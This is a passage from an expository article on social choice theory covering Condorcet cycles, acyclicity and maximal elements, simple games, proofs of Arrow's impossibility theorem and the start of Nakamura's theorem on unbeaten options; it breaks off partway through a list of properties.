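# Arrow's impossibility theorem and the existence of maximal elements under majority-type voting rules

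## Preferences, maximal elements and voting rules described by winning coalitions

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into a collective preference or decision. Its best-known result is Arrow's impossibility theorem, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. It shows that with three or more options, no non-dictatorial method that meets Arrow's conditions always turns individual rankings into a group ranking. A related line of work, going back to a 1979 theorem by the game theorist Kenjiro Nakamura, has a weaker requirement. It examines when majority-type voting rules are certain to leave at least one option that no other option defeats. Both results arise from the same difficulty, which can occur with only three voters.

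Three voters compare options A, B and C by majority vote on each pair. Voter 1 ranks them A, B, C from best to worst, voter 2 ranks them B, C, A, and voter 3 ranks them C, A, B. Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so A beats B two to one. By the same margin, B beats C because voters 1 and 2 prefer it, and C beats A because voters 2 and 3 prefer it. The majority preference is therefore a cycle, and whichever option the group picks, two of the three voters prefer the same other option.

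The Marquis de Condorcet described this "paradox of voting" in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that each voter has a best option and could choose it, but combining their preferences leaves the group with no best option. Condorcet, his contemporary Borda and several later writers responded by studying how particular voting procedures behave. Arrow instead wrote down properties that a procedure might need and asked which procedures have them. That approach requires an exact definition of a consistent preference, and there are several candidates.

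### What a consistent preference is

Economists treat preference as a relation between two options. *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice* (Border, 2012) remarks that a stated preference for riding a motorcycle is incomplete, because the listener will want to know what the alternative was. The notation x ≻ y means that a voter or a group considers x strictly better than y. Strict preference is asymmetric, so if x ≻ y, then not y ≻ x. When neither x ≻ y nor y ≻ x holds, x and y tie.

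A preference relation doesn't show how strongly a voter prefers one option to another. Arrow left out strength deliberately because he saw no sense in adding one person's utility to another's. A profile is a list with one preference relation for each voter. The agenda is the set of options up for decision, which may be part of a larger set.

Asymmetry alone permits the circle above, so theorists add one of these conditions:

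- Negative transitivity: if x ≻ y, then any third option z is worse than x or better than y.
- Transitivity: if x ≻ y and y ≻ z, then x ≻ z.
- Acyclicity: no chain of strict preferences x₁ ≻ x₂ ≻ … ≻ xₘ leads back to its starting option.

Negative transitivity and asymmetry together describe an ordinary ranking in which ties may occur. Suppose x ties with y and y ties with z, but x ≻ z. Negative transitivity then gives x ≻ y or y ≻ z, and each contradicts a tie. Ties are therefore transitive, so the options fall into groups of equals. Next suppose x ≻ y and let x′ be an equal of x. Negative transitivity gives x ≻ x′ or x′ ≻ y, and the tie excludes x ≻ x′, so x′ ≻ y. The same reasoning works for the equals of y. Each group therefore ranks entirely above or entirely below any other.

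Conversely, suppose x ranks above y. Then any z ranks either below x or at least as high as x, and in the second case z ranks above y.

Arrow worked with weak preference, the relation "at least as good as", and required it to be complete (any two options can be compared) and transitive. This is equivalent to requiring strict preference to be asymmetric and negatively transitive. Border, following the economist David Kreps, notes that the two kinds of preference correspond one-to-one, with x at least as good as y exactly when y ≻ x fails.

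For asymmetric relations, each condition in the list implies the ones below it. Suppose ≻ is negatively transitive, with x ≻ y and y ≻ z. Applying negative transitivity to x ≻ y, with z as the third option, gives x ≻ z or z ≻ y. Since y ≻ z, asymmetry rules out z ≻ y, so x ≻ z and the relation is transitive. Now suppose ≻ is transitive and x₁ ≻ x₂ ≻ … ≻ xₘ. Transitivity gives x₁ ≻ xₘ, and asymmetry then rules out xₘ ≻ x₁, so the relation is acyclic.

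The converse of each of these implications fails, as examples with three options show. Suppose first that x ≻ y and that z ties with both. This relation is transitive because it contains no chain of two preferences. It is not negatively transitive, because x ≻ y even though z is neither worse than x nor better than y. Now suppose instead that x ≻ y and y ≻ z, while x ties with z. This relation is acyclic but not transitive, since transitivity would require x ≻ z. Kretz and Puppe (2025), in *Arrovian Independence and the Aggregation of Choice Functions*, use this second relation to distinguish acyclicity from transitivity.

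Border thinks any sensible notion of strict preference must be asymmetric and transitive, but is less strict about ties. A coffee drinker may be indifferent between n and n + 1 micrograms of sugar for every n, and still care a great deal about the difference between one microgram and ten million. Indifference is then not transitive, so negative transitivity, the strongest condition, fails, yet the drinker does not seem unreasonable. A tie can also be ambiguous. Someone offered a holiday in Cork or in Ayr may find them equally attractive or may have no view on how they compare, and the strict preference relation is the same in both cases. Negative transitivity is therefore debatable even for one person, and requiring it of a group is a further step.

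### Acyclicity and the existence of a maximal element

An option on an agenda is a maximal element if no other option on the agenda is better. Border distinguishes this from a greatest element, which is at least as good as every other option. The two coincide in a ranking with ties, but when some pairs of options cannot be compared, a maximal element may not be a greatest element. Maximality is the natural minimum requirement for a choice, because someone who picks a non-maximal option passes over a better one on the agenda.

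Acyclicity is exactly the condition that secures this minimum on finite agendas:

*A strict preference has a maximal element on every finite, nonempty set of options if and only if it is acyclic.*

Suppose first that the preference is acyclic, and take a set of n options. Start at any option x₀. If x₀ is not maximal, move to some x₁ in the set with x₁ ≻ x₀, and continue in the same way from x₁. If no option were maximal, the moves could continue forever. Since there are only n options, some option would then appear a second time after at most n moves, and the options between its two appearances would form a cycle, contradicting acyclicity. The search must therefore stop at a maximal element.

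Conversely, suppose there is a cycle x₁ ≻ x₂ ≻ … ≻ xₘ ≻ x₁. Then the finite set {x₁, …, xₘ} has no maximal element, because xₘ is better than x₁ and every other member is worse than the one before it.

The words "every finite set" matter because a cyclic preference can still have a maximal element on some sets. If A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A and D is better than all three, then D is maximal in {A, B, C, D}, but {A, B, C} has no maximal element. Kumabe and Mihara (2011), in *Preference aggregation theory without acyclicity*, stress that a preference with a maximal element on one particular set need not be acyclic, and that an acyclic preference can lack a maximal element on an infinite set.

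For the infinite case, let the options be the whole numbers 1, 2, 3, …, with larger numbers better than smaller ones. This is a ranking without ties, so it satisfies all the conditions above, but it has no maximal element because n + 1 is always better than n. The proof for finite sets fails here because an ascending chain need not repeat an option.

An acyclic preference can lack a maximal element even when the set of options is bounded. In *On the Existence of Undominated Elements of Acyclic Relations*, Salonen and Vartiainen (2004) take as options the points on a circle of radius one. For each point there is exactly one better point, which lies a distance of 1 clockwise along the circle. Moving repeatedly to the better point would lead back to the start only if a whole number of steps equaled a whole number of laps, which is impossible because a lap has length 2π and π is irrational. The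 preference is therefore acyclic, but no point is maximal because each has a better one.

Bergstrom (1975), in *Maximal elements of Acyclic Relations on Compact Sets*, proved that an acyclic relation has a maximal element on any compact set (in ordinary space, a closed and bounded set) if it is also continuous. Continuity here means that if x is better than y, then x is also better than every option close enough to y. The relation on the circle is not continuous, because the one point better than y is not better than any of y's neighbours.

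When preferences are continuous and the set of options is compact, the infinite case reduces to the finite one. Suppose no option is maximal. Then every option is worse than some x. For each x, the set of options worse than x is open by continuity, so by compactness finitely many of these sets, say those for x₁, …, xₖ, cover all the options. Each of x₁, …, xₖ is therefore worse than another of them, so these k options contain a cycle, which is impossible if preferences are acyclic.

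Elections and committees mostly deal with finite agendas, where none of this machinery is necessary. Every finite agenda contains something to choose exactly when the preference is acyclic.

### Simple games

The definitions so far apply to one person or to a group. A voting rule produces a group's preference from its members' preferences. In a large family of voting rules, a list of winning coalitions completely describes each rule.

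A coalition is any set of voters. A simple game is a list of the coalitions that are winning; the others are losing. The whole group wins and the empty coalition loses. *Bounds for the Nakamura number* (Freixas and Kurz, 2017) also requires the game to be monotonic, meaning that adding members to a winning coalition keeps it winning. A minimal winning coalition is a winning coalition that becomes losing if any member leaves, and listing these is enough to describe a monotonic game.

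A simple game yields a voting rule in which option x beats option y exactly when all members of some winning coalition prefer x to y. Rules of this form are majority-type rules. The core of an agenda is the set of options on it that no other option on it beats, which are the maximal elements of the relation "beats" on that agenda.

In a committee of five where any three members can make a decision, 16 of the 32 coalitions (counting the empty one) are winning: ten with three members, five with four, and the full committee. The ten with three members are the minimal winning coalitions. This is an example of a quota rule, in which a coalition wins if it has at least q of the n voters, with q = 3 and n = 5. Simple games also cover rules that treat voters unequally, such as when shareholders have different numbers of votes or a committee's chair must belong to every winning coalition.

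Under this definition, members who are indifferent between two options do not count towards the quota. If two of the five members prefer x to y, one prefers y to x and two are indifferent, neither option beats the other, even though x has a majority among those with a preference. The definition also uses the same list of winning coalitions for every pair of options and ignores third options when comparing two. It therefore excludes the Borda count, which awards points for each place on a ballot, because moving a third option up or down can change which of the other two finishes ahead.

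Assuming monotonicity, on the other hand, loses no generality here. If all members of a coalition that contains a winning one prefer x to y, then x beats y whether or not the larger coalition is itself listed as winning. Kumabe and Mihara, whose framework does not require monotonicity, note that the relation "beats" is the same for a game and for its monotonic cover, the game in which every coalition that contains a winning one also counts as winning.

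Several properties of simple games determine how the rule behaves.

A game is proper if a coalition and its complement (everyone else) are never both winning. In a monotonic game, this is the same as saying that any two winning coalitions share a member. Properness makes "beats" asymmetric. If x beat y through one winning coalition and y beat x through another, a shared member would have to prefer x to y and y to x. The committee of five with quota three is proper, because any two groups of three drawn from five people must overlap. With a quota of two, it is not proper. Members 1 and 2 can replace variant B of a proposal with variant A, members 3, 4 and 5 can put B back, and the exchange can go on indefinitely. Freixas and Kurz begin from this situation, in which instability arises with only two options, whereas a Condorcet paradox needs at least three.

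A game is strong if, for every coalition, at least one of the coalition and its complement is winning. In a strong game, when no voter is indifferent between x and y, one of the two must beat the other. Majority rule with five voters is strong, since any split leaves at least three voters on one side. If the quota is raised to four, the game is no longer strong, because neither side of a three-to-two split is winning. Majority rule with four voters is not strong either, because neither side of a two-to-two split has a majority.

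A veto player is a voter who belongs to every winning coalition. Majority rule with five members has no veto players. Under unanimity, all five members are veto players. If a winning coalition needs at least three members, including the chair, then only the chair is a veto player, but the chair cannot win alone. A dictator can win alone, because the winning coalitions are exactly those that contain the dictator.

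Kumabe and Mihara (2008), in *The Nakamura numbers for computable simple games*, list two standard facts about how these properties are related. A game with a veto player is proper, since all its winning coalitions contain that player. And a game is dictatorial if and only if it is strong and has a veto player. Suppose i is a veto player in a strong game, and take any coalition that contains i. Its complement lacks i and therefore loses, so the coalition wins because the game is strong. Every coalition without i loses, so i is a dictator. Conversely, a dictator belongs to every winning coalition, and to exactly one of any coalition and its complement, so a dictatorial game has a veto player and is strong. A committee that wants every contest between two options settled therefore cannot give someone a veto without making that person a dictator.

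### The same ballots under different rules

Let the committee of five face the agenda A, B, C with these rankings:

- Members 1 and 2: A, B, C
- Member 3: C, A, B
- Members 4 and 5: B, C, A

Members 1, 2 and 3 prefer A to B. Members 1, 2, 4 and 5 prefer B to C. Members 3, 4 and 5 prefer C to A. Each coalition has at least three members, so under majority rule A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. This is Condorcet's cycle again, so the core is empty.

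This cycle is possible only because the three coalitions, {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4, 5} and {3, 4, 5}, have no member in common. Anyone who belonged to all three would have to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no ranking allows. Freixas and Kurz use the same coalitions to illustrate that any two winning coalitions in this game share a member, but three need not. The test for unbeaten options relies on the game's Nakamura number, which is the smallest number of winning coalitions that can have no member in common.

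Keep the ballots and change the rule, or the circumstances, and each of the consistency conditions turns up in turn.

| Rule | What beats what | Strongest condition met | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five | A beats B, B beats C, C beats A | Asymmetry only | Empty |
| Member 5 absent, three of four | A beats B, B beats C | Acyclicity | A |
| Four of five | B beats C | Transitivity | A and B |
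| All five | Nothing beats anything | Negative transitivity | A, B and C |
| Three of five, with a compromise D in second place on every ballot | D beats A, B and C, which still form a cycle | Asymmetry only | D |

The table covers only one profile. A rule passes a consistency test only if it passes on every profile, so a failure in the table is conclusive, but a pass is not. As decisions need more support to pass, the group relation in the table becomes more consistent but contains fewer strict preferences, until under unanimity it is a fully consistent ranking in which all alternatives tie.

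The row with the absent member shows a practical difference between acyclicity and transitivity. Suppose the chair takes the options one at a time, starting with C, and keeps the current option unless the next one beats it. A ties with C two to two, so C stays. B then beats C three to one and is adopted. But A beats B three to one, so the committee has ended one full pass through its agenda with a beaten option.

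If the relation is transitive, no option beats the final one, t. Suppose some option o did. If o was in place at some point, a chain of replacements leads from o to t, so t beats o by transitivity, which contradicts asymmetry. If o was never in place, it failed to beat the option s that was in place when o came up. Either s is t or, by transitivity, t beats s. Since o beats t, o beats s in both cases, a contradiction. If the relation is only acyclic, a finite agenda still has an unbeaten option, but one pass through the options may miss it.

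An option can be in the core even if every voter prefers something else to it. Kumabe and Mihara give an example in which three voters decide by majority, and the majority preference cycles among a, b and c. They add a fourth option, d. The first voter prefers only a to d, the second only b, and the third only c. No majority prefers any one option to d, so d is alone in the core, even though it beats nothing. (The voters' preferences in this example are acyclic but are not full rankings.) Core membership does guarantee that there is no other option on the agenda that every voter prefers, since the whole group is a winning coalition.

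### Ranking the options or choosing one

How consistent a group's preference must be depends on what the group will use it for. A hiring committee with one post and a fixed shortlist needs only one candidate whom no other candidate beats. In the table's last row, D meets this condition even though A, B and C form a cycle. If D then takes another job, each of the remaining candidates is beaten by another. A committee that has to be ready for withdrawals therefore needs acyclicity, which guarantees an unbeaten candidate in whatever finite set remains.

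In a full ranking, two candidates who tie must also have the same relation to every other candidate. With a quota of four in the example, A ties with both B and C, but B beats C, so no ranking can place A level with both.

Arrow required a full ranking of the options. According to Kretz and Puppe, he also acknowledged that this was a strong assumption and that it would be enough for a group to be able to make collective choices. Kumabe and Mihara make the same distinction in their work on simple games, where some rules always yield a maximal element among three or more options even though ranking those options is generally impossible. Whether a voting rule can decide consistently therefore depends on whether the group must rank all the options or only find one that is unbeaten.

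## Testing for a full ranking: Arrow's theorem

Arrow's conditions for a group ranking took their standard form in the 1963 edition of his 1951 book, *Social Choice and Individual Values*. There are five of them:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule accepts every profile of individual rankings, with or without ties.
- Group ranking: the result is always a ranking of all the options, ties allowed.
- Weak Pareto: if every voter strictly prefers x to y, so does the group.
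- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if each voter compares x and y in the same way in two profiles, the group also compares x and y in the same way in both.
- No dictator: there is no voter whose every strict preference becomes the group's on every profile.

The theorem is that these conditions conflict:

*If there are at least three options and finitely many voters, no rule satisfies all five conditions.*

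Weak Pareto applies only when all the voters agree. A dictator in Arrow's sense need not decide every comparison, since other voters may settle those on which the dictator is indifferent. Unrestricted domain requires a rule to handle many profiles even in a small committee. Three options have 13 rankings, counting those with ties, so three voters can submit 13³ = 2,197 profiles.

To illustrate independence, suppose three voters rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. They then reconsider B, and their rankings become B, A, C; C, A, B; and B, C, A. All three have moved B, but nobody has reversed A and C, so independence requires the group to rank A and C as it did before.

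With only two options the conditions are compatible, because a majority vote on the single pair meets all of them.

### The 1951 conditions and Blau's correction

*A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, Arrow's 1950 article that preceded the book, uses two other conditions instead of weak Pareto. Positive association requires that if the group prefers x to y, it still does after x moves up in some voters' rankings and nothing else changes. Non-imposition requires that for any x and y there is some profile on which the group prefers x to y.

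Together with independence, these two imply weak Pareto. The group prefers x to y on at least one profile. If x is moved to the top of every voter's ranking there, the group still prefers x to y by positive association, and now every voter does too. Independence then requires the group to prefer x to y on every profile where all voters do. The 1963 theorem therefore rules out more voting rules, because its assumption here is weaker.

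The older independence condition requires the group to choose the same options from a set in two profiles if each voter ranks the options in that set the same way in both. When the group has a full ranking, this is equivalent to the version for pairs, because comparisons of pairs determine which options are at the top of any set, and choices from sets of two reveal those comparisons.

The mistake was in the domain condition. Arrow didn't want to assume that every ranking could occur, so in his 1951 book he required only that there be some three options that voters could rank in any way. In 1957 J. H. Blau pointed out that this is not enough. In a simple counterexample, there are four options, and voters can rank A, B and C however they like, but every voter puts D either first or last. The group takes its ranking of A, B and C from voter 1 and puts D wherever voter 2 puts it. The result is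 always a ranking that respects unanimous preferences, and how it orders any two options depends only on how the voters compare those two. Yet no voter is a dictator, because voters 1 and 2 each decide only part of the ranking.

The 1963 edition closed the gap by requiring the rule to accept every profile. Murakami (1961), in *A Note on the General Possibility Theorem of the Social Welfare Function*, accepted Blau's criticism but thought that Blau's revised theorem rested on much stronger assumptions than Arrow's and so lost practical significance. In Murakami's view, the essence of Arrow's argument was unharmed. The example supports this, since voter 1 still dictates the ranking of the three options that voters can rank freely. More generally, if a rule meets the ranking condition, weak Pareto and independence, the theorem for three options applies to any freely ranked triple by itself,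 so some voter dictates within that triple. But that voter need not dictate the ranking of all the options.

### A proof through decisive coalitions

The proof starts with a rule that meets every condition except possibly the ban on dictators. It then tracks which coalitions can impose their preferences to show that the rule has a dictator.

A coalition *prevails* on x over y if the group prefers x to y whenever all members do and everyone else has the opposite preference. By independence, it is enough to find one profile with these individual preferences in which the group prefers x to y. A coalition is *decisive* if, on every pair, the group adopts any strict preference its members share, whatever the others prefer. The two properties are equivalent, although decisiveness looks far stronger.

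*Step 1 (expansion): a coalition that prevails on one pair is decisive.*

Suppose S prevails on x over y, and let z be any third option. Let the members of S rank x first, y second and z third. Let everyone else put y above both x and z, and rank x and z either way. The group prefers x to y because S prevails there, and y to z because everyone does. By transitivity, it prefers x to z. Since this holds however those outside S rank x and z, independence implies that the group prefers x to z whenever all members of S do.

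A similar profile lets us replace x instead of y. Let S rank z, x, y, and let everyone else put both z and y above x. The group prefers z to x because everyone does, and x to y because S prevails on that pair. So it prefers z to y, whatever outsiders think about that pair. By replacing one option at a time, we can get from the original pair to every other pair, including the reverse, since x over y gives x over z, which gives y over z, which gives y over x.

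*Step 2 (one side or the other): of any coalition and its complement, at least one is decisive.*

Let the members of S rank x, y, z in that order, and let everyone else rank y, z, x. Everyone prefers y to z, so the group does too. By negative transitivity, the group must also prefer y to x or x to z. If it prefers x to z, S has prevailed, since everyone outside S prefers z to x. If it prefers y to x, the complement of S has prevailed, since everyone in S prefers x to y. By expansion, whichever side has prevailed is decisive.

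This step needs a full ranking. If only strict group preference had to be transitive, the group could prefer y to z and leave x tied with both, so neither side would have won.

*Step 3 (common part): the voters who belong to both of two decisive coalitions form a decisive coalition.*

Let S and T be decisive sets of voters. Suppose voters in both sets rank x above y and y above z, voters only in S put x and z above y, and voters only in T put y above x and z. All other voters may rank the options in any order. The group then prefers x to y because S is decisive, and y to z because T is decisive, so by transitivity it prefers x to z. Only the voters in both sets had to prefer x to z, so they are decisive on that pair and, by expansion, on every pair. S and T must share at least one voter, because otherwise the group would prefer x to z on every profile, even when all voters prefer z to x,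 which would violate weak Pareto.

Now suppose that no single voter is decisive. By Step 2, for each voter the coalition of everybody else is decisive. Applying Step 3 repeatedly shows that the intersection of all these coalitions is also decisive. But this intersection is empty, because each voter is missing from one of the coalitions, and that contradicts Step 3. So some voter is decisive alone, and that voter is a dictator. The argument requires finitely many voters because repeating Step 3 combines only finitely many coalitions.

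In *Decisive coalitions and coherence properties*, Bossert and Suzumura (2009) prove both expansion and the common-part step from transitive strict preference alone, without assuming that the group can compare every two options. Only Step 2 uses the full ranking. In *Arrow's Decisive Coalitions*, Holliday and Pacuit show that this matching of properties to steps is systematic. Given unrestricted domain and independence, consistency requirements on group preference correspond to axioms about decisive coalitions, and an algorithm computes the axiom from the requirement for a broad class of cases.

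Acyclicity is too weak even for expansion, as a seven-voter rule from Bossert and Suzumura shows. With three options on the agenda, x beats y if somebody prefers x and nobody prefers y, or if exactly five voters prefer x and exactly two prefer y. Five voters therefore prevail when the other two oppose them. They are not decisive, though, because x no longer beats y if one of the two changes sides and makes the vote six to one.

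The rule is odd, but it never produces a cycle. Three victories around a cycle would have at most six opponents in total, so at least one of the seven voters would oppose none of them and would therefore be indifferent among all three options. A five-to-two victory leaves no voter indifferent, so all three victories would have to be unopposed. Every voter would then be indifferent among the three options, so none of them could beat another.

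### The proof with three voters

Dana, Emil and Fay use some rule that meets all the conditions except perhaps the last. First let Dana rank A, B, C while Emil and Fay both rank B, C, A. All three prefer B to C, so the group does too. The group must then prefer either A to C or B to A. If it prefers A to C, Dana has prevailed alone against the other two and is a dictator. Suppose instead that it prefers B to A. Then Emil and Fay are decisive as a pair.

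Next let Emil rank A, B, C while Dana and Fay rank B, C, A. By the same reasoning, either Emil is a dictator or Dana and Fay are decisive as a pair. Suppose the pair is decisive.

Fay belongs to both pairs, so Step 3 applies with these rankings:

- Fay: A, B, C
- Emil: C, A, B
- Dana: B, C, A

This is Condorcet's profile. Emil and Fay make the group prefer A to B, and Dana and Fay make it prefer B to C. The group must therefore prefer A to C, although only Fay does, and Dana and Emil both prefer C to A.

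Expansion then extends Fay's power to other pairs. For A over B, suppose Fay ranks A first, C second and B third, while the others put C above both A and B. The group prefers A to C because Fay prevails on that pair, and it prefers C to B because everyone does. So it prefers A to B, however Dana and Emil rank those two. Repeating the argument covers the remaining pairs.

Most of this argument applies to majority rule, since any two of the three voters are decisive. Majority rule departs from it on Condorcet's profile, where Dana and Emil outvote Fay on C against A, which completes the cycle.

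### Familiar rules under the test

The definition of pairwise majority decision must account for indifferent voters. Under the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, the group finds x at least as good as y if at least as many voters find x at least as good as y as find y at least as good as x. An indifferent voter counts on both sides and so does not block a group preference, unlike under the quota rules described earlier. The rule satisfies weak Pareto and independence and has no dictator. It fails only the ranking condition, because it can produce Condorcet's cycle.

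Unanimity avoids cycles and fails anyway. Let two voters submit these rankings:

- Voter 1: C, A, B
- Voter 2: B, C, A

Both voters prefer C to A, so C beats A. They disagree about A and B and about B and C, so B ties with both. Negative transitivity would require B to be worse than C or better than A, and it is neither. Step 2 excludes this pattern. Under unanimity neither voter is decisive alone, so the coalition {1} and its complement {2} both lack power.

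Dictatorship passes the ranking test, since the group adopts one voter's ranking. It also satisfies weak Pareto and independence, so the only condition it violates is the ban on dictators. A rule that ranks A first, B second and C third regardless of the votes violates only weak Pareto, and the Borda count violates only independence.

In *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow*, D'Antoni (2024) checks every candidate rule for three voters and no ties. The three voters can divide in eight ways on any pair of options, and weak Pareto settles the two unanimous cases. D'Antoni shows that the ranking condition, weak Pareto and independence also force a rule to treat all pairs of options alike and to reverse its result when every voter reverses. The other six divisions therefore form three pairs of opposites, and a rule can decide each pair in two ways, which leaves 2³ = 8 rules. Without weak Pareto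 and independence, there would be more than 10¹⁶⁸ rules.

| Rule | Group preference when the voters disagree | Rankings that produce a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Dictatorship (three rules, one per voter) | That of one fixed voter | None |
| Majority rule | That of the two who agree | A, B, C; B, C, A; C, A, B |
| Minority rule | That of the one who disagrees | A, B, C; B, C, A; C, A, B |
| Reversed dictatorship (three rules, one per voter) | The opposite of one fixed voter's | Fixed voter: C, B, A; others: B, C, A and C, A, B |

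In the last row, the group prefers A to B and B to C because the fixed voter has the opposite preferences, and it prefers C to A because every voter does.

The number of candidates rises to 128 with four voters and 32,768 with five, so for larger groups D'Antoni constructs the cycle directly. Take a coalition that prevails although no smaller part of it does. If it has two or more members, divide it into parts P and Q. Since P alone does not prevail, the voters outside P together do, and likewise for Q. Let the whole coalition prefer x to y, everyone outside P prefer y to z, and everyone outside Q prefer z to x, with the opposite preference elsewhere. No voter holds all three preferences or all three opposites, so every voter has a proper ranking, but the group preference is a cycle. If the coalition is a single voter who is not a dictator, some coalition without that voter also prevails.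 The group preference is then a cycle when the single voter prefers x to y, the other coalition prefers y to z, and everyone prefers z to x.

### Proofs from 2025 and 2026

Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, extend D'Antoni's method to rankings with ties and strengthen the conclusion. If a rule meets unrestricted domain, weak Pareto and independence, always gives a comparison between any two options, and has no dictator, then on some profile the group preference cycles through all the options, however many there are. They argue that no option could then count as first.

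That claim is too strong when the cycle includes ties, which their definition permits as long as one step is strict. Under unanimity, the two voters above produce such a cycle, in which C beats A, A ties with B, and B ties with C. The group has no ranking, but B and C are both unbeaten.

Another recent proof works with strict rankings and looks at single profiles. Bonifacio (2026), in *Dictatorial profiles*, calls a profile dictatorial for a rule if the group's ranking coincides with some voter's and no voter with a different ranking can change the group's ranking alone. He first shows, without assuming weak Pareto or independence, that if every profile is dictatorial, the group's ranking always coincides with the same voter's. He then shows that a rule with a non-dictatorial profile cannot satisfy both weak Pareto and independence.

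The second half includes an argument that works well on a small example. Suppose two voters rank B, A, C and A, C, B, and the group ranking is A, B, C, which neither of them submitted. Now suppose the first voter switches to B, C, A and the second to C, A, B. Neither voter's preference between A and B or between B and C has changed, so by independence the group still prefers A to B and B to C, and hence A to C. But both voters now prefer C to A, which violates weak Pareto.

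Bonifacio generalizes the trick by giving each voter a new ranking, made by cutting the group's ranking wherever that voter reverses two neighbouring options and putting the resulting blocks in the opposite order. If no voter submitted the group's ranking, every new ranking puts the group's last option above its first, while each voter still compares the group's neighbouring options as before. So without ties, the group's ranking must always be one that some voter submitted, which already excludes any rule that builds a new compromise ranking.

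Rajsbaum and Raventós-Pujol (2026), in *A Combinatorial Topology Approach to Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, give a geometric proof of the theorem for two voters and three options by counting how many times a closed curve in the plane winds around a point. They then show that this case implies the theorem for any larger finite electorate and any larger set of options. They also use the method to identify which restrictions on preferences allow a non-dictatorial rule, and to disprove an earlier conjecture about the shape of such restrictions.

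Anyone who wants a full group ranking still has to give up another of the theorem's conditions. Most of the dispute has been about unrestricted domain and independence.

### Whether a rule must accept every profile

Arrow argued for unrestricted domain on the grounds that people adopt a voting rule before they know which preferences it will have to handle. If they don't want to assume anything about those preferences, the rule has to work for every possible combination of preferences. Serge Kolm also argued that, even when preferences are known, people may need to consider what a procedure would have done if they had wanted something else in order to justify it.

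However, people often do know something in advance about how others will rank the options. When people dividing a pie care only about their own slices, no one will rank a smaller slice above a larger one, so a rule need not handle such a ranking. Arrow agreed that in such cases a rule should have to cover only the profiles that could arise.

Arrow also showed that restricting preferences may help little. In his 1950 example, two people share ten units of each of two goods. One of them receives 5 units of the first good and 1 of the second, or 4 and 2, or 3 and 3, and the other receives the rest. Both people are selfish and always want more of each good. This would fix their rankings if there were only one good. But here no division gives either person at least as much of both goods as another division does, so each person could still rank the three divisions in any order. That is enough for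 the theorem to apply, and it implies a dictator over those three options. To be useful, a restriction has to exclude profiles like Condorcet's, as single-peaked preferences do for majority rule when the number of voters is odd.

The economist Ian Little made a more radical objection in 1952. He argued that if tastes change, there is a new world and a new social order, and the new order need not resemble the old one. Paul Samuelson similarly held that welfare economics needs a social ordering for only one profile, whichever it happens to be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Amartya Sen and others have argued that Little's objection is better aimed at independence than at the requirement that a rule accept every profile. A rule can accept every profile without coordinating its results across profiles, and it is only required to coordinate them by independence.

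In 1976, Robert Parks, and independently Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, tried to block this way out with impossibility theorems that work within a single profile. They replaced independence with neutrality, which requires that if each voter compares x with y in the same way as z with w, the group must as well. Samuelson ridiculed the condition because it forbids a society to consider anything about two options except who prefers which. The single-profile theorems are therefore only as convincing as neutrality, which is a strong assumption.

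### Whether third options should count

Arrow introduced independence with the example of an election in which a candidate dies after the votes are cast. He argued that the choice among the survivors should not depend on how voters had ranked the dead candidate, because otherwise the result would depend on whether the candidate died before or after polling day. He also gave an example of a points count in which removing a losing candidate, whom every voter ranks below the winner, turns the win into a tie.

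Bengt Hansson objected in 1973 that Arrow had confused two conditions. In the story, an option disappears while the voters' preferences stay the same, whereas the independence condition concerns changes in preferences over a fixed set of options. A rule can satisfy the story's condition and still violate independence. For example, a group could add up the points once, over all the original candidates, and keep the resulting order for whoever remains. A candidate's death would then never change the order of the survivors, but that order would still depend on where voters had ranked the dead candidate. Georges Bordes and Nicolaus Tideman have defended Arrow's reading. The story at least shows why someone might want the ranking to be independent of candidates who are no longer available.

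In 1963 Arrow gave a different argument for independence. A society can observe preferences among the options it has, but not preferences about unavailable options, so its decisions should not depend on the latter. As Gerry Mackie points out, independence also excludes preferences about available options. In the United States presidential election of 2000, it seems right that a comparison of Al Gore and George W. Bush should not depend on how voters ranked Abraham Lincoln. But independence also makes their rankings of Ralph Nader irrelevant, even though he was on the ballot and voters' opinions of him were as observable as their opinions of Gore and Bush. The observability argument therefore supports a narrower condition than the one in the theorem.

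Iain McLean defends independence as a protection against manipulation. Under a points count, voters can help their favourite by insincerely placing a strong rival last. Proofs of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem on strategic voting systematically link such opportunities to violations of independence. This is a serious concern in elections, where voters choose what to report. It matters less to an economist who already knows people's preferences and wants to judge which policy is better overall, a task that was a large part of what Arrow had in mind.

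Independence does not by itself make a group ignore everything except preferences, though critics have also blamed it for this. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter is rich, Paul is poor, and a proposal would move a little money from Peter to Paul. In a second situation, Peter is poor and Paul is rich, and the proposal would again move money from Peter to Paul. Paul favours both transfers and Peter opposes both. Independence allows the group to approve the first and reject the second, because they involve different pairs of options.

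The other conditions remove this freedom. Suppose that society consists only of Peter and Paul, that both situations and both transfers are among the options to be ranked, and that the rule must accept any preferences they might have. If the group approves the first transfer over Peter's objection, Paul has prevailed on one pair. By expansion, he is decisive on every pair, so the group must approve the second transfer too.

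## Testing for an unbeaten option: Nakamura's theorem

If a group only has to find an unbeaten option, what matters is how many options its rule can handle. Nakamura's 1979 theorem gives the exact limit for each majority-type rule. Applying it takes three steps:

1. Check that a list of winning coalitions fully describes the rule.
2. Find the rule's Nakamura number, which is the smallest number of winning coalitions with no member in common. If there is a veto player, the number is infinite.
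3. Count the options. If there are fewer than the Nakamura number, every profile leaves at least one option unbeaten. If there are as many or more, some profile leaves none.

For the committee of five under majority rule, the Nakamura number is 3, so an unbeaten option is guaranteed with two options but not with three.

### Which rules the test covers

Andjiga and Moulen (2003), in *Preference aggregation, collective choice and generalized binary constitutions*, show that a list of winning coalitions describes a rule exactly when the rule has these properties:

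- Whether x beats y depends only on which voters prefer x to y. It makes no difference whether the others oppose x or are indifferent.
- The rule is neutral, so it treats every pair of options alike.
- The rule is monotonic, so x never stops beating y because more voters come to prefer x.

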